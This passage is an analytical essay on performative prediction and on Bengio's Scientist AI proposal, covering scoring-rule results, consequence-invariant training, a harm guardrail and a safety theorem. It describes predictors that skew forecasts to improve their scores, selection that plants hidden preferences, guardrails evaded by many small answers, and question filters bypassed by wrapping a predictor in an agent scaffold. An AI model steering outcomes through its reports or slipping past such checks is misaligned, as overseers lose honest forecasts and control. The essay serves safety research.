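*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for events with two outcomes. In Chan's "drift" model, the probability moves a fraction α of the way from its original value p towards the forecast. Reporting p can be the best choice only when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. This is true even if an auditor penalises misreporting, because a very small misreport incurs almost no penalty but still improves the score.

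For squared error with an audit penalty of strength k, the best report is

p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

as long as the denominator is positive and the result is between 0 and 1. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.25, an unaudited forecaster reports 0.65. A penalty of strength 4 brings this down to 0.61. The cold-room illustration is the drift model with p = 0.5 and α = 0.8. There the denominator is negative without an audit, so the honest report is the worst choice, and a penalty stronger than 1.2 makes it the best.

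Chan also models "reversion", where a confident forecast undermines itself. For example, voters may stay at home if a forecaster says their candidate is almost certain to win. Chan counts any report other than the original probability as manipulation, but this standard is questionable in cases of reversion. If the original probability is 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the probability in Chan's model falls to about 0.64, so the "honest" report is quite wrong once people have read it. It makes more sense to ask for a fixed point, meaning a report that is still accurate after people have read it.

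Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount and penalising misreporting. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from the outcome and does best by telling the truth. As Chan acknowledges, an auditor would need to know the true probability, and it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, and they allow almost any relation between forecast and outcome. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some relations have a single fixed point but give a better score to another forecast. Setting aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point when the relation is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones.

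The maximum error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For two outcomes and squared error, the proven bound is half the strength of the influence. Suppose the probability of an event is 0.7 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, so the influence is 0.2. The accurate forecast is 0.875, but forecasting 1 scores slightly better and raises the probability to 0.9. The forecast is then off by 10 percentage points, the most the bound allows.

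When there are only two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence them can choose a scoring rule that makes the forecast's error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee needs extremely unequal stakes, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster still has a reason to favour one of them.

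With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. At best, the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to the predictor's influence on the outcome.

To see how large errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. The report's average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. The simulated worlds were all linear, so these figures are only a first estimate for real forecasts, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

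### Rewarding influence and merely permitting it

All these results assume a forecaster that considers how its report will affect the world when choosing what to report. Many training methods don't work that way. One method is to publish a forecast, record how often the event happens, fit the next forecast to that record, and repeat. Each fit treats the record as given, so a forecast is not rewarded for having made the event easier to predict.

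In the cold-room illustration, this method moves a first forecast of 0.9 to 0.82, then to 0.76, and eventually to 0.5, while the expected squared error rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The method trades a good score for an accurate forecast, which a process that rewarded influence would never do.

The forecasts still affect the world. If the newspaper starts at 0.5 and refits after each publication, its forecast falls to 0.1 and the bank probably survives. If it starts at 0.7, the forecast climbs to 0.9 and the bank probably fails. The starting point matters enormously to the savers, but training never favours either final forecast because of its effect on the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several methods of this kind, including gradient descent and a prediction market in which each trader is small, reach or come close to fixed points under suitable conditions.

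Developers can easily bring back the reward for influence by accident. Suppose a company has two versions of the cold-room predictor, one that reports 0.9 and one that reports 0.5. It tries each for a month and keeps the one with the smaller error. The first has an expected error of 0.15 and the second 0.25, so the company keeps the less accurate one. It has selected for influence even though neither version was trained to influence anyone.

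The same can happen with the planner. Suppose an engineer tries several equations for the room and keeps the one that brings the fewest complaints. The limit on the dial is 18 degrees, but the tenants would like 19 or more. An equation that overstates the heat loss, as 2 degrees an hour instead of 1, makes the planner turn the heater on at 19. The room then alternates between 19 and 20, and the complaints stop, so the engineer keeps the false equation because of its effects. The preference for a warmer room is now built into the planner's forecasts, and someone reading the dial would not find it.

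### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is an attempt to build a very capable predictor without this kind of hidden preference. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an AI system needs all three components of agency (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence) to pose the dangers that worry them most. Their design tries to keep only intelligence. They restrict both affordances and goal-directedness to leave a margin for error, limiting the predictor's outputs to probabilities and training it to have no goals.

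They also warned that a question-answering system could acquire goals from an apparently harmless objective. If its training rewarded long-term accuracy, it might do well by making the world more predictable, as the cold-room predictor does by reporting 0 or 1.

In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposed measuring agency in bits. If about one move in a hundred is good in Go, and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, then random play wins with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Singling out something that rare takes about 660 bits. The laws of physics would score zero, since they don't achieve goals despite opposition. Bengio hopes that predictors biased towards some complicated goal are as rare among all possible predictors as winning players are among random ones.

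This argument needs care because training often finds rare things. A network can learn to play Go like the best humans just by predicting moves in records of their games, without any reward for winning. Training for accurate prediction finds this rare skill because good players produced the data. Training on human writing could similarly produce a predictor with human goals, and the design has to prevent this.

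### Separating what is true from what someone said

To address this, the programme rewrites the training data. "Contextualisation" turns an ordinary sentence into a record that a particular source said it at a particular time. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements go in as plain facts. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a predictor trained on the rewritten data would learn about the people who make them, but it would have no reason to treat the claims as true.

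The predictor then has to explain the records. Whenever a source asserts something, one candidate explanation must be that the assertion is true, so the predictor has to estimate how likely that is. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, such as the writer's intentions. Users can then ask what is true, not just what a person would write next.

In the test room, the caretaker's log would become records that someone typed "on" or "off" at certain times. A user could ask how likely the temperature is to fall below 18 degrees if the heater stays off. The answer shouldn't get worse just because the caretaker seems careless, whereas a language model continuing the log may start to imitate the carelessness.

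The 2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the programme was most likely to be hard, Bengio cited the risk that the meaning of the predictor's "true" might gradually change. Another person pointed out that attackers could tamper with the labels. Bengio replied that the pipeline would use the factual label only for data whose truth is known, which reduces the risk but makes the pipeline depend heavily on whoever assigns the labels.

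### Training that ignores the effects of forecasts

The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from some initial assumptions and a fixed dataset. Any question that doesn't contradict the data has only one correct answer, so the ideal predictor can't choose between answers based on their effects.

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that no part of the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. This excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results and choosing between versions by their error after release, as the company with the two cold-room predictors did. Bengio and colleagues do allow later observations into the dataset as ordinary records for a new round of training. The refitting method for the newspaper works much like this, so repeated rounds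 could still move the forecast from 0.7 to 0.9, even though nothing rewards the predictor for its influence.

The predictor must also be able to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. To do this, it treats a published forecast as an intervention. During training, it answers questions like "How likely would the event be if the system output q, regardless of what it would otherwise have said?" For the cold room, a good predictor answers 0.1 + 0.8q. Ordinary software outside the predictor, called the scaffold, then searches for a q that equals the predictor's answer for that q and finds 0.5.

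The scaffold would find three forecasts for the bank, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and would have to choose one. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow it to choose the safest by an explicit rule that people can inspect, so it would publish 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the forecast that commits least about the future. It would then publish 0.6, and the bank would be more likely than not to face a run. The safer choice is surely better for the savers, but it means that the system as a whole is steering the outcome. The goal has moved from the predictor to the scaffold, so people can at least see it.

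All this depends on the predictor giving accurate answers about outputs it would not normally produce, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. If the newspaper has printed forecasts between 0.1 and 0.3 for years, it has little evidence about how readers would react to 0.9.

### A mathematical test for hidden preferences

Bengio and colleagues also try to define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider swapping future events in a way that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged. A predictor with no preference about the future should give the same answers after the swap, apart from the change of names. The ideal posterior provably has this property. They require training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

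In their example, a number z goes up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that z will go up, and this becomes the actual probability, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. A predictor could use this to bring z to 10 by forecasting 0.75 whenever z was below 10 and 0.25 whenever it was above.

Now swap left and right. Write b(z) for the forecast minus one half, so that a positive b pushes z upwards. An invariant predictor must satisfy

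b(−z) = −b(z)

A predictor steering towards 10 breaks this rule because it pushes upwards at both 5 and −5, but one steering towards 0 obeys it because it pushes downwards at 5 and upwards at −5. The definition therefore rules out only some steering. Bengio and colleagues point this out, and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they don't analyse. Real situations seldom have a mirror image, so I suspect the informal requirement will provide most of the protection in practice. It is also easier to check, because an inspector can read the training code and the rule for choosing versions.

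### The guardrail and the theorem

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

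A hundred answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 would all pass the guardrail, but if their effects combined, they would raise the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They have to assume that even a perfect predictor behind this guardrail would stay within that limit. The guardrail also depends on silence being safe, which isn't always true, for example when a doctor treating an emergency asks the question.

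The main theorem concerns predictors that would exceed the overall limit, which it calls dangerous. At every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before any training, all predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. For example, if at most one predictor in a million in any group is dangerous and training increases that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a thousand.

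The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and the rest is multiplication. The argument for safety depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small.

| Quantity | Why it might be small | What could make it large |
|---|---|---|
| R, the share of dangerous predictors | Serious harm takes many coordinated errors | One underlying error that produces all the others |
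| C, the increase during training | Training gets no signal about consequences | Danger that happens to go along with accuracy |

To illustrate R, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1 in 100 chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making every one would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers say the theorem doesn't assume independence and the number is only meant to give a sense of scale.

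The independence matters a great deal, though. A planner with one wrong number in its equation makes the same mistake every cold hour of the winter. Similarly, a guardrail that makes the single error of treating flattery as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 turns. If one predictor in a thousand made that error, R would be at least one in a thousand, however many turns the harm required. The paper's appendix includes a general caveat that the estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training objective. Whether they do has to be tested empirically.

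Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. A simpler result doesn't need the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, and the system is then safe if the ideal posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't cover the imperfect predictors that people would actually use.

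LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That seems too strong, since an accurate answer can help someone do harm, and the guardrail exists partly for that reason.

### An agent made from factual questions

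Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, isolated mistakes, hazards that the data don't reveal, or groups of predictors that affect one another. It also covers only part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a system to report what it has learned when it could say something else. A predictor might have internal information that never appears in its stated explanations.

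The most important limit here is that the predictor can still be part of an agent, for example if a scaffold combines it with an untrusted one. To keep people from turning the predictor into an agent, Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask only factual questions and would filter out questions about what an agent would do. They are optimistic that these restrictions, along with another copy of the system that filters out harmful requests, may be enough.

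This restriction may achieve little, as the planner shows. Its software could query the predictor for the temperature under each of the eight heating schedules. These are factual questions about a room, and none mentions an agent. If the software then picks a schedule by the usual rule, the result is a complete planner, even though the predictor has no preference about the temperature. If the goal were dangerous, the filter would have to recognise the harm from individual questions, many of which might look innocent.

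Bengio and colleagues regard this as both a strength and a limit of the design. If a system needs agency, they want it in code that people can read, with the predictor checking each proposed action. A goal written in the scaffold is easier to find than one encoded in billions of network weights, but this protects people only if whoever writes the scaffold wants a safe system.

### Whether its effects shaped the forecaster

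The programme implies a criterion that differs from all the earlier ones. A predictor starts to resemble an agent when the effects of its forecasts have helped determine which predictor training produced. A predictor whose forecasts merely have effects doesn't meet this criterion, whether or not it can foresee them.

| System | Have the effects of its forecasts shaped it? | Anticipatory by Rosen's definition |
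|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It makes no forecasts | No |
| Screen forecast | No | Only if changing a display counts |
| Forecast trigger | No | Yes |
| Planner | No, if its equation comes only from measurements | Yes |
| Copied controller | It computes no forecasts | No |
| Language model trained only on human text | No | Yes, once a program runs its commands |
| The same model after rewards for commands that worked | Yes | Yes, once a program runs its commands |
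| Bacterium | Yes, over generations, if its early response counts as a forecast | Yes, by Rosen's example |

The table depends on treating the forecaster separately from the rest of the system. An engineer may well have chosen the forecast trigger because it keeps rooms warm, but its subtraction would be the same if it had never been connected to a heater. The forecaster can't be separated this way in *Escherichia coli*, because the cells that passed on the early response were the ones it had helped survive.

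Rosen's definition depends only on how the finished system is connected. The planner with the accurate equation and the planner with the exaggerated one are equally anticipatory, since both act on a forecast. They differ in the history of their equations, one of which came from measurements while the other was kept because tenants liked the result.

History also has a weakness as a criterion, because it can give two identical machines different verdicts. If the engineer had arrived at the exaggerated equation through a faulty thermometer, the planner would heat the room in exactly the same way, but its effects would not have shaped it. History is therefore better as evidence of what a predictor is likely to do than as an account of what it is. The theorem likewise defines a dangerous predictor by the harm it would cause, and uses the training only to estimate how likely such a predictor is.

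An investigator who can repeat the training doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of it. In the cold-room illustration, people go out when they expect a cold room. Suppose that in a second version they close the windows instead, so that the probability of a cold room is 0.9 − 0.8p when the predictor reports p. The only accurate report is still 0.5. Training for accuracy will therefore produce a predictor that reports 0.5 in both versions. Training that rewards the score after publication will produce one that reports 0 or 1 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, where reporting 0 or 1 carries an expected penalty of 0.9. The test resembles the one in *Discovering Agents*, which checks whether a policy would change if its consequences did, but here the accurate answer stays the same, so any change must come from the reward for influence.
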